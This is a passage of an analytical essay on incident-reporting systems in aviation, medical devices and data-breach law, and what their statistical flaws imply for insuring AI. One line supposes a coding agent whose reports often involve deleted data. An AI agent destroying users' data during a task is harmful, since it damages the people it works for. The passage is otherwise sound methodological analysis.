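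Nobody checks most of the reports either. *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from what the flight recorder measured, though it gives no figures.

NASA does defend one statistical use of the data, which is to set a minimum for how often a type of event occurs. doc.surf's *aviation safety reporting system* gives the example of 34,404 altitude overshoots reported between 1988 and 1994, which implies that at least that many happened. This is reasonable if the reports are accurate and the analysts have removed duplicates, but an insurer could use the figure only to set a minimum price.

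It is unclear how far the true number exceeds the minimum, because neither NASA's briefing nor the FAA's guidance estimates the share of events that go unreported. But for bird strikes, GAO cites an estimate that up to 80% of those involving civil aircraft never reach the FAA's separate Wildlife Strike Database, so the true total could be as much as five times the recorded one. The FAA requires pilots to report only strikes that cause significant damage, so the missing ones are probably mostly minor.

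Outsiders can't easily measure the probability that an incident is reported to ASRS, because NASA removes the details they would need to match reports with radar or flight recorder data. Removing those details keeps the reports confidential, which encourages people to file them.

### NASA's attempt to measure rates

In 1997 NASA began a project to get around these problems, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers phoned a random sample of pilots instead of waiting for pilots to report. They asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in a recent period, eventually set at 60 days, and how often the pilot had experienced events such as bird strikes and engine failures. The answers supplied both incident counts and exposure. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that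 valid conclusions about a whole population require this kind of probability sampling. Interviewers completed 25,720 airline pilot interviews between 2001 and 2004.

NASA's team sampled from the FAA's public register of pilots because there was no complete list of airline pilots. It decided against using a pilots' union's membership list, partly to stay independent. Pilots could remove their names from the register. The register also didn't show who worked for an airline, so the team kept only pilots with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer's certificate. This left about 37,000 pilots, out of perhaps 100,000 who flew for airlines. Captains and pilots of the largest aircraft were overrepresented.

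The team reported that over 80% of pilots completed the interview, but that figure left out the 24% of the sample whom interviewers never located. After allowing for them, GAO put the response rate at between 64% and 67%. That is still respectable for a telephone survey, but the team never checked whether the pilots it missed differed from those it reached.

Chance variation made changes in the frequency of rare events hard to detect. The team wanted to detect a 20% change from one year to the next with 95% confidence. If events are independent and exposure stays the same, a 20% increase from a count of n is detectable when 0.2n exceeds 1.96 × √(n + 1.2n), which requires an n of about 211. With 8,000 interviews a year, at least one interview in 38 would have to include a report of the event. In the team's own simulations, 8,000 interviews were enough for only about half of the main questions.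 One statistician estimated that the survey would need 40,000 pilots for complete engine failure.

Analysts also risked counting events more than once. If a plane with three pilots hit a bird, all three could report it. Analysts could count each report as a third of a bird strike, but only if they knew how many pilots were on board. To protect pilots' identities, the questionnaire didn't link events to particular aircraft, and many pilots had flown more than one type.

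### The dispute over the NAOMS data

FAA officials objected that NASA's early estimates for the whole air system didn't match their other sources. NASA replied, in effect, that the survey was better at measuring trends than totals. The two agencies had agreed not to release results until working groups of aviation experts had reviewed them, but the groups never received the raw data and disbanded without reaching a consensus.

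NASA then refused an Associated Press reporter's request for the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and a House committee held a hearing in October 2007. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire Trouble* (2009) suggests that the results would otherwise have remained in "benign neglect". NASA eventually released a version with details removed to protect the pilots. GAO shared NASA's concern about confidentiality but thought it unlikely that anyone could identify an airline pilot from the raw data. It pointed out that other agencies let approved researchers use far more sensitive records under strict conditions.

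The two main reviews of NAOMS differed. GAO called it a successful proof of concept whose problems a new survey could overcome. The National Research Council recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero event counts were implausibly large and that pilots often rounded their answers. The public data also grouped flight hours into broad bands, which made the denominator of any rate less precise.

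These conclusions are compatible because GAO mostly judged the method, while the Council judged the data that NASA released. The Council also agreed that a survey could produce valid rates. NAOMS is therefore weak evidence against surveys in general, but it does show that random sampling doesn't make up for unclear questions and a poor list of people to sample from.

### Where aviation gets its frequencies

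Aviation's most reliable frequencies are those for accidents. Operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, as FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* sets out, and an airliner crash is hard to hide. Analysts divide the number of accidents by departures, passengers or flight hours, which they can do before anyone has established the causes. This matters because investigators had published final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, according to Airways.

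However, fatal accidents are so rare that even a complete count is noisy. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025 and 15 in 2024, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the classical credibility formula, 12 accidents would get a weight of only about 0.11, and at that pace it would take 90 years to reach the 1,082 needed for full credibility.

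Recorded flight data can provide much larger numbers. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes, airlines use software to pick out particular events in data from their aircraft's recorders. The data can cover every flight on a suitably equipped aircraft, whether or not the pilot noticed a problem or wanted to report it. Three US airlines had such programmes in 1997, and 21 did by October 2008. The FAA cited this growth as a reason to doubt that NAOMS would be needed. But recorders can't show what a pilot intended, and small private aircraft typically don't have them.

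Counting more events doesn't necessarily help an insurer. The FAA recorded over 1,600 runway incursions in 2025, about 1% fewer than the year before, while the two most serious categories rose by 44%, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. That implies an increase from nine to 13, which is small enough to be chance, but someone who looked only at the total would have missed it. The National Research Council wrote in 2009 that no one had shown that changes in the rate of incidents, or even of nonfatal accidents, predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. An accurate near-miss rate would therefore not be enough for an insurer to set a price.

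Aviation insurers typically price an airline's cover on the value of its aircraft, how much it flies, how many passengers it carries and its past claims. For a private plane, they also look at the pilot's experience and the type of aircraft. ASRS can't replace any of this information, because an underwriter can't use anonymous records to assess a particular airline. ASRS also passes reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of processing them, so its database leaves out the events most likely to produce a large claim.

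### What this means for an AI version

Several researchers have proposed an ASRS for AI, and the case for using one to find hazards is strong. Much like an airline in 1974, a company that deploys AI agents can learn from a near miss while its competitors remain exposed to the same fault. If an AI scheme received a few thousand reports a year and only one in 280 led to a useful warning, the scheme could still easily be worth a few million dollars.

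Persuading people to report AI incidents might be harder, however. The FAA controls pilots' licences, so it can offer them something valuable in return for reporting. Engineers who build or deploy AI systems generally have no licence to lose, and their employers may worry more about lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator can't easily protect them from. Under the EU's AI Act, reports also go to authorities that can punish the companies filing them, much like the arrangement that people in aviation distrusted in 1975. A separate body with no enforcement powers would probably receive more reports of near misses.

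None of this would let insurers calculate how often incidents occur. Aviation could use a voluntary scheme without knowing what share of incidents were reported because it already had accident investigations and counts of flights. AI has no industry-wide equivalent of either. For pricing, the better models are recorded flight data and a more careful version of NAOMS. AI companies could search their own logs for defined kinds of failure, and researchers could survey a random sample of businesses about how many systems they run and what losses they have had. Unlike those who ran NAOMS, the researchers should record which system was involved in each incident and decide, before the first interview, who can see the data.

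## Mandatory reports on medical devices

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, but US law requires the makers of medical devices to report. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. At that rate, it receives 1,082 reports, the simplest standard for full credibility, in about five hours. The FDA nevertheless warns against using these reports to calculate rates.

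### Who reports, and what a record contains

A manufacturer must report when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, so the law covers some near misses. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after learning of the event, or five working days if the event calls for urgent action to protect public health.

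Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Deaths go to both the FDA and the manufacturer, while serious injuries normally go only to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

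Most events therefore reach the record only if someone tells the manufacturer and the manufacturer decides that the event qualifies. If hospitals passed on half of all events and manufacturers filed reports on 80% of those, the reporting probability would be 40%, even though most manufacturers were obeying the law.

Each record gives the date of the event, the date the manufacturer became aware of it and the date the FDA received the report. An analyst can therefore separate slow discovery from slow filing, which the public accounts of OpenAI's incidents don't allow. The record also gives the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient, the device's identity, and a written description. It has no field for the cost of the event or the number of devices in use.

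FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates, track changes in rates or compare devices. It cites under-reporting, inaccurate reports, unverified causes and a lack of information about how often people use each device.

The FDA is replacing the MAUDE database, but the warning about its data will probably still apply. In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned for it to replace MAUDE in May. The changeover seems to have been delayed, or the two systems overlapped, because The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using the old database in mid-July. AEMS should make old reports easier to search and chart, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026)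 points out that the duty to report stays the same, and the law firm expects more people to misread the data. AEMS carries its own notice that reports cannot establish how often events occur.

### How many events go missing

GAO estimated in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and found that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. Hospitals had no legal duty to report then, so the estimate is too old to use to adjust today's counts for underreporting. The finding about serious problems still gives some reason to doubt that unreported incidents are mostly minor.

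More recent evidence comes from surveys of health workers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools 16 studies in which about 45% of respondents had come across an adverse event involving a device, and 17 studies in which about 17% had ever reported one. The share of events that get reported could be much lower than the 38% obtained by dividing these figures, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one counts as someone who reports. The results also varied enormously between studies.

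Some events appear more than once, which biases frequency estimates upwards. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files contain four records of it. Liu and colleagues' method for fallen trees, which relies on repeat reports, would be hard to apply here because the reports aren't independent. A manufacturer often files because a hospital has told it about the event.

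### Late reports

The best evidence on delay comes from a 2025 study in the medical journal The BMJ. Its researchers took 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, and compared the date when each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date when the FDA got the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

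| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline seems to include undated reports, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports are known to have been late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

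A count made six months after manufacturers learned of the events would have missed about 11% of the dated reports. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so an actuary who scaled up every manufacturer's latest count by the same average correction would overestimate the total for most manufacturers and greatly underestimate it for those three.

Delay can also make events look slightly worse at first than they were. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, so an early count for any period will contain too high a proportion of deaths.

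One of the manufacturers, Becton Dickinson, disputes that it held back complaints. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), the company attributes its reports to a retrospective review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, which it connects with an inspection in March 2020. If so, the reports are evidence of a low reporting probability before the review as well as a long delay. Plotting them by date of receipt would make device failures appear to rise suddenly, only because the company had searched its records more thoroughly.

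### Misfiled deaths and hidden summaries

A report filed on time can still be in the wrong category. Lalani and colleagues (2021) examined reports that manufacturers and others had filed as injuries or malfunctions, or had left uncategorized. They searched these reports for words that suggest a death, read a sample, and estimated that about 31,500 of the reports described a patient's death.

This leaves the total number of events unchanged but makes them look less severe on average. Suppose that 100 reports include five deaths, and that an insurer expects to pay $2 million for a death and $20,000 for anything else. The average cost is $119,000. If one of the deaths is recorded as a malfunction, the average falls to about $99,000, and a price based on it would be 17% too low.

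Until 2019, a programme called alternative summary reporting let some manufacturers send the FDA quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and the FDA didn't add them to MAUDE, its public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that these summaries covered more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. The FDA's public files contain about 939,000 device records for that year, so the public was missing roughly a third of the combined total. The gap would have been much larger for devices whose makers had permission to use the summaries. Such a device would have looked safer than a competitor's only because its events were reported differently.

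The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and published the old reports in separate files. But summary reporting continued under other exemptions, some of which the agency never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). The article describes a BMJ study, published in November, in which 57% of summary reports carried a code meaning that nobody had identified a problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were wrongly labelled as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. MAUDE has a field for the number of events in each report, but analysts who rely on it will underestimate how often events occur if companies enter too low a number.

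Reporting practices can shape the whole database. *FDA MAUDE adverse event medical device safety trends analysis 2026* (Chen, 2026) counts 14.4 million reports from 2020 to 2025 and finds that diabetes devices account for more than half of them. The trend in total reports therefore largely reflects reports on products such as glucose monitors, and would be of little use to an insurer of surgical robots.

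### What happened with AI-enabled devices

Some medical devices already contain AI, so their incident records are a direct preview of AI incident data. Many medical AI incidents will also be recorded there, because the EU's AI Act leaves most incidents involving these devices to medical device law. Manufacturers must report incidents by law, a regulator has collected the reports for decades, and researchers can read them.

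Most AI devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for reports on 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found them for only 52, or about 6%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 events, which involved 36 devices, or 5.2% of its sample. The devices without reports might be safe, hospitals might rarely use them, or staff might not recognise their errors. An insurer would charge very different prices in those three cases.

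Existing reports are concentrated in a few products. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, drawing on a set of 823 AI devices. Two product categories, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, produced 63% of the reports. The four largest categories produced 82%. The paper's text also attributes more than 98% of events to fewer than five devices, which contradicts its own breakdown by category. Babic and colleagues caution that the two leading products may not be unusually bad, because their makers may just be more diligent about reporting. If so, an insurer that set premiums by counting reports would charge those makers more for their diligence.

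Many of the reports also have little to do with AI. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to both, the device had not been involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer recorded an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the error.

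*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) tried to measure how many reports involve the algorithm. Of the 429 reports reviewed, 108 (25%) were judged potentially related to AI, and 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The AI-related share could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, or lower if some of the 108 were unrelated to AI. An insurer covering only failures of the algorithm would face more than a twofold range in frequency, even before allowing for unreported events.

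Lyell and colleagues looked at 266 events over six years. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems getting data into the AI, such as a poor image, while 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Problems with how people used the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients. This suggests that an insurer should care about how a hospital uses an AI system as well as which system it buys. A policy that covered only algorithmic errors would exclude most of these events.

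The records are also less complete than those for other devices. In Babic and colleagues' sample, 32% of reports had no event date, compared with about 22% for devices in general, and none gave the location of the event. Analysts can't calculate the full delay between the harm and the report without the event date, and they can't easily tell whether an AI system does worse in some kinds of hospital than in others if they don't know the location.

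Still, the reports contain some information about risk. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that manufacturers recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a MAUDE report (27%), but only 29 of the 851 without one (3.4%). Part of the difference may be because widely used devices attract more reports and more recalls. Two thirds of the recalled devices had no MAUDE report, so an insurer that assumed devices without reports were safe would have missed them.

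It is just as hard to tell whether adding AI makes a device more dangerous. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that was sold for about three years before its maker added machine learning. In those years the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Eight reports are too few for a reliable baseline, and a fair comparison would also need the number of operations before and after the change.

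### AI failures that the form cannot record

The device reporting system handles events one at a time, but Babic and colleagues argue that many of the most important AI failures only show up across many patients. Suppose a diagnostic tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The tool is badly wrong, but a doctor looking at one case has nothing to report, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still turn out to be healthy.

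They identify three other problems that a manufacturer currently has no way to report as adverse events:

- **Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome that the AI predicts. A tool developed for general admissions might go wrong in an intensive care unit, where the same signs can mean something different.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of patients. If a manufacturer trains a glucose monitor on obese younger men and sells it to older men who aren't obese, its accuracy may gradually fall.
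- **Instability** means that the AI gives very different results for patients who are medically alike. Someone has to compare at least two patients to notice it.

The codes are also too coarse for software. In the international scheme that Ren and colleagues used, one top-level category covers problems with both ordinary programs and AI systems. Reporters can also choose a code meaning that no suitable term exists, and they did so 15,295 times between April and August 2026, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. Most of those uses probably have nothing to do with AI, but the code doesn't show which ones do.

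New codes would help with instability that someone has noticed in individual cases. They wouldn't help much with drift, which often involves no event to attach a code to. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. If those reports included the number of patients, they would also give insurers a measure of exposure, which MAUDE has never had.

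### Comparing reports with other reports

Researchers often try to compensate for missing exposure data with *disproportionality analysis*. They check whether a type of event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. The method is also common in drug safety. For example, *Ephedrae Herba-Associated Adverse Events* compares 379 reports on one group of herbal medicines with 644 reports on others.

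*Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* covers 6,915 reports up to April 2026 on four catheter systems that treat irregular heartbeats with electrical pulses. The table separates one system, Varipulse, from the other three.

| | Life-threatening | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varipulse | 124 | 279 | 403 |
| Other three systems | 156 | 6,356 | 6,512 |

Life-threatening events make up 124 of the 403 Varipulse reports (30.8%) and 156 of the 6,512 others (2.4%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of about 12.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that such events made up the same share of both sets, so a ratio this high is a good reason to investigate.

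The figure of 12.8 does not mean that a Varipulse patient is 12.8 times as likely to have a life-threatening event, because the table counts only reports, not patients treated. Varipulse has 124 reports of such events, and the other three systems have 156 combined. If Varipulse had been used on as many patients as the other three combined, its rate would be about a fifth lower than theirs. But Varipulse was the last of the four to get clearance, so it has probably been used on fewer patients, and its true rate may well be higher.

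The method works without exposure data because greater exposure raises a product's life-threatening reports and its other reports in the same proportion. Dividing one by the other cancels the exposure, and also cancels the reporting probability if it is the same for both kinds of event. This makes the method fairly robust when one company reports everything more diligently than another. But the resulting ratio cannot be converted back into a rate.

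The ratio also depends on how many minor events a company reports. If Varipulse's maker had filed another 6,000 reports of trivial malfunctions, life-threatening events would have fallen to 1.9% of its total and the warning would have disappeared, though patients would have been no safer. The result also depends on which outcome is compared. Varipulse looks worse than the other three on life-threatening events but better on deaths, which make up 1% of its reports and 2.6% of theirs.

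For AI, disproportionality analysis could be an easy way to notice that an unusually large share of one coding agent's reports involve deleted data. An insurer could then ask a customer who uses that agent about backups and permissions, but it couldn't use the disproportionality ratio to set a premium.

### Counting the patients

Sales figures are the simplest way to add a denominator. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel used in radiotherapy, compares MAUDE reports with yearly US sales figures obtained from the manufacturer. Dividing reports by sales gives a reporting rate, which is more useful than a count alone but, like an ASRS count, can only set a minimum. This method also requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and the number of units sold doesn't always match the number of patients treated.

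In a registry, by contrast, participating hospitals enrol everyone who receives a certain kind of device and record what happens to them later. If a registry follows 20,000 patients and 200 of them need another operation within a year, the frequency is 1%, whether or not anyone sends the FDA a report. The registry also includes patients who had no complications, whom MAUDE leaves out.

Active surveillance applies the same idea to data that hospitals and health insurers already collect. Analysts define a group of treated patients and search their records for complications. *Revolutionizing Utility of Big Data Analytics in Personalized Cardiovascular Healthcare* cites the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which uses electronic health data, and the DELTA network, which looks for safety signals automatically. An editorial published with the BMJ study of late reports calls this kind of surveillance essential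 and MAUDE a useful addition to it. The FDA already accepts some manufacturer reports drawn from registries, health records and insurance claims, and marks them with a special exemption number.

These methods have their own gaps. The health record has to include which device the patient received, and for AI it would also have to include the software version and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. Hospitals that join a registry may be better run than those that don't. A complication that nobody diagnoses won't appear in any of these sources. Analysts also have to decide in advance which outcomes to look for, so a registry that tracks repeat operations could easily miss a new kind of failure that one nurse had clearly described in a report to the manufacturer.

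## Breach notices and the pricing of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for insuring AI. Insurers began selling it with little loss data, the risk kept changing, and a flaw in one popular product could hit many customers at once. They had a public record of incidents, though, because laws forced companies to disclose many of their data breaches. Analysts have used that record to estimate how often large breaches happen and which companies suffer them. But it contains very little about what breaches cost. Two careful studies of it also differed on whether breaches were getting worse.

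### What each law puts on record

California's SB 1386, which took effect in 2003, required organisations to tell residents when someone had probably acquired their unencrypted personal data. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) reports that 48 of the 50 states had similar laws by January 2015, and the other two have since passed them. The laws were meant to help people protect themselves, not to create statistics, but non-profit groups combined the notices with press reports to build datasets. The best known is the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's chronology of US breaches.

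Later rules added new audiences:

| Rule | Who receives the notice | Deadline | Information about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1386 | People whose data was exposed | Without unreasonable delay | None required |
| EU's GDPR | Data protection regulator, plus the people affected if they face a high risk | 72 hours after discovery | None required |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules | Investors | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Any material impact, in words or figures |
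| EU's NIS2 directive | National cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | Severe financial loss can make an incident reportable |
| US CIRCIA, not yet in force | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment | Ransom payments need their own report |

The number of notices depends heavily on the law. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reports that European regulators received 64,684 notices in the GDPR's first nine months. The US chronology had taken more than ten years to reach 4,571 breaches. The GDPR covers many small accidents, so the higher count does not necessarily mean that Europe was less secure. Companies send the notices to a regulator, which usually keeps them confidential.

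CIRCIA could eventually produce the largest US record of cyber incidents. Congress passed it in 2022 and wanted a final rule by autumn 2025 (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 organisations that would have to report. But the final rule only reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, but the government can exempt what they submit from disclosure, so insurers may never see it.

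### How many breaches are missing

Informal surveys of security professionals suggest that between 60% and 89% of incidents go unreported, according to Edwards and colleagues, who note that nobody can confirm these figures. To estimate the total number of incidents, an analyst would multiply the reported count by 2.5 using the lower figure, or by about nine using the higher one.

Surveys of companies suggest an even larger gap. In one that Wheatley and colleagues cite, 28% of firms had suffered a breach of fewer than 100,000 records in 2018. (A record is one item of personal information, such as a card number or a login.) If that rate held across the roughly 109,000 US firms with more than 100 employees, they would suffer about 30,500 breaches a year. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's chronology grew by about 1,150 entries a year between September 2015 and May 2019, less than 4% of that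 number. The true reporting probability is probably higher, since the survey responses may include breaches that no law requires companies to disclose.

Fabio Bisogni and colleagues instead compare states with different laws. Suppose that a state with a strict law has 60 known breaches per 10,000 companies and a similar state with a weaker law has 40. If companies in the two states are equally likely to suffer a breach, at least a third of the breaches in the second state are missing. This is a minimum because the strict state will have unreported breaches too. The comparison is also imperfect because one breach often affects people in many states, so a strict law in one state can reveal breaches at companies based elsewhere. Edwards and colleagues suggest looking for a jump in reports when a state's law changes, which would avoid comparing different states.

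Different reporting rules can also distort comparisons between industries. US hospitals must report breaches of more than 500 medical records to the federal health department. In Wheatley and colleagues' 2019 data, medical organisations account for about 39% of US breaches above 10,000 records. This may be because hospitals are easy targets, or because they report more of their breaches than other organisations do.

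Many known breaches are also listed without their size. Edwards and colleagues left out about half of the 4,571 entries they downloaded because those entries had no record count.

### Two studies of the same decade

Edwards and colleagues analysed the other 2,253 breaches, which became public between 2005 and September 2015. They separated negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, from malicious ones, such as hacking. The median negligent breach exposed 383 records and the median malicious one 3,141. They also tried models in which the typical size of a breach, or the number of breaches per day, changed over time. They kept a more complicated model only if it fitted well enough to justify its extra parameters, and the best models included no change over time. They concluded that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased.

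Edwards and colleagues also showed how easily chance could look like a trend. The security company Symantec had reported that exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. That figure counted one breach as 200 million records, later corrected to 3.1 million, which cuts the rise to 282%. When the researchers simulated breaches from their model without a trend, total records rose by that much in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

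Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They combined two databases and studied only the 619 breaches above 50,000 records reported worldwide between January 2007 and April 2015. These were less than 10% of events but contained over 99% of the records. Their frequency was stable at about 76 a year, but the largest were getting larger.

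| | Edwards and colleagues | Wheatley and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 2,253 in the US, of any known size | 619 worldwide, above 50,000 records |
| Main size model | Log-normal | Pareto with a maximum |
| What can change over time | The typical size | The heaviness of the tail and the maximum |
| Trend in frequency | None | Almost none |
| Trend in size | None | Large breaches growing |

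### Fitting a heavy tail

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a breach above some threshold u is larger than x is:

P(size > x) = (u / x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. To fit the curve, an analyst chooses a threshold u, takes the n breaches above it, and estimates α as n divided by the sum of ln(size / u) over those breaches. If α stays about the same at higher thresholds, the Pareto curve describes the tail reasonably well. A high threshold keeps ordinary breaches out of the estimate but leaves less data. The standard error of α is roughly α/√n, so an estimate from 50 breaches could easily be off by 14%.

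Wheatley and colleagues estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Their model fitted the data much better with a maximum breach size, which they put at about 200 million records in 2015. With a maximum near that size, a breach above 50,000 records has about a 4% chance of exceeding 10 million if α is 0.57, and a 10% chance if α is 0.37. Edwards and colleagues' log-normal curve for malicious breaches implies a chance of about 3.5%.

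The maximum matters a great deal for the average. Whenever α is 1 or less, a Pareto distribution with no maximum has an infinite mean, so an insurer that paid per record could not calculate a pure premium. Once there is a maximum, the mean is finite but depends heavily on where the maximum is. These figures use an α of 0.37 and a threshold of 50,000:

| Assumed maximum | Median breach | Average breach |
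|---|---|---|
| 200 million records | 288,000 | 5.7 million |
| 3 billion records | 311,000 | 31 million |

The typical breach hardly changes, but the average rises more than fivefold. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the maximum from only the 50 breaches that exceeded about 5.4 million records. They warned that their estimate might not hold, since Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users.

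A far larger breach had already happened in 2013, when hackers stole data on all 3 billion Yahoo accounts. Yahoo disclosed the breach only in December 2016 and gave the full number in 2017, so neither study could have included it. The 619 breaches in the 2015 study averaged about 3.2 million records. Adding Yahoo's would have raised the average to 8 million.

Missing a few of the largest events also biases the estimate of α upward. Suppose an analyst should have 100 breaches from a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.5, but the five largest are missing. The estimate of α would typically be about 0.59, and the estimated chance that a breach exceeds 200 times the threshold would fall from 7.1% to 4.4%. Losing five breaches at random would lower the estimated frequency of breaches by 5% but leave the estimate of α about the same on average.

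### Why the studies disagreed

The main reason is probably that the two models let different things change. Edwards and colleagues let the typical breach size drift but kept the spread of sizes fixed, while Wheatley and colleagues looked for changes in the tail. If ordinary breaches stay the same while the largest ones grow, the typical size barely moves, so a model like the one Edwards and colleagues used can easily miss the change.

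That can't be the whole explanation, because Edwards and colleagues separately tested 214 breaches of at least 500,000 records and still found no trend. But their data covered only the US, and they grouped hacking with insider theft and card fraud, so growth in hacking alone could have been hard to see.

The evidence for a heavier tail wasn't overwhelming in 2015 either. Edwards and colleagues chose between models using a criterion that applies a penalty of ln(n) for each extra parameter. In Wheatley and colleagues' model, letting α change raised the log-likelihood from −1020.7 to −1017.0. Under that criterion, the improvement is worth 7.4 points, against a penalty of about 6.4 for 619 breaches. The criterion therefore favors a changing tail, but so narrowly that two competent analysts could reasonably have reached different conclusions.

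Both studies also dated breaches by when they became public, so changes in disclosure could have affected either result.

### What later data showed

Later data mostly supported the gloomier view, but only for hacking. Wheatley and colleagues' 2019 paper covers 1,713 US breaches above 10,000 records, from January 2005 to September 2017. Hacks above 10,000 records became about 8% more frequent each year, and hacks above a million records became about 19% more frequent. Accidental disclosures, insider theft and lost hardware showed no clear trend in size. The total number of breaches above 50,000 records stayed stable, which hid the growth in hacking.

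The forecasts from both earlier studies were too low. Edwards and colleagues gave a 16.2% chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records in the three years from September 2015. In that time Yahoo disclosed two much larger breaches, and Equifax disclosed one of more than 140 million records. If such disclosures were independent, the chance of three or more under their model would be less than one in 1,000. Wheatley and colleagues had expected the worldwide total of breached records to double to about four billion within five years. By September 2017, the total for the US alone was about 14 billion.

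More data didn't settle which distribution to use. For hacks since 2014, a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum breach size fitted the 2019 data about equally well. An analyst who needs to estimate the risk of a breach larger than any observed still has to choose between them on other grounds.

The 2019 paper's forecast shows how wide the resulting ranges are. Its median forecast for the second half of 2018 was 0.5 billion hacked US records, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The paper reports an outcome of about 4.5 billion and describes it as close to the median, but unless the figure is a misprint, it was nine times the median. The outcome was still within the forecast range, but a range that includes both 0.5 billion and 5 billion is not much help in setting a budget.

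Reporting delays made the latest years look safer. In a sample of breaches added to one database in late 2012, half had taken more than 49 days to appear and a tenth had taken more than 570. The last two years of data in the 2019 paper had about 80% of the usual number of breaches, which the paper attributes to late reports rather than better security.

Hacks also came in clusters. By 2017 the variance of the half-yearly count was about 3.5 times its mean. Under Mahler and Dean's formula, full credibility for frequency would therefore take about 3,800 hacks instead of 1,082, and the dataset had 623 after nearly 13 years.

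### From stolen records to dollars

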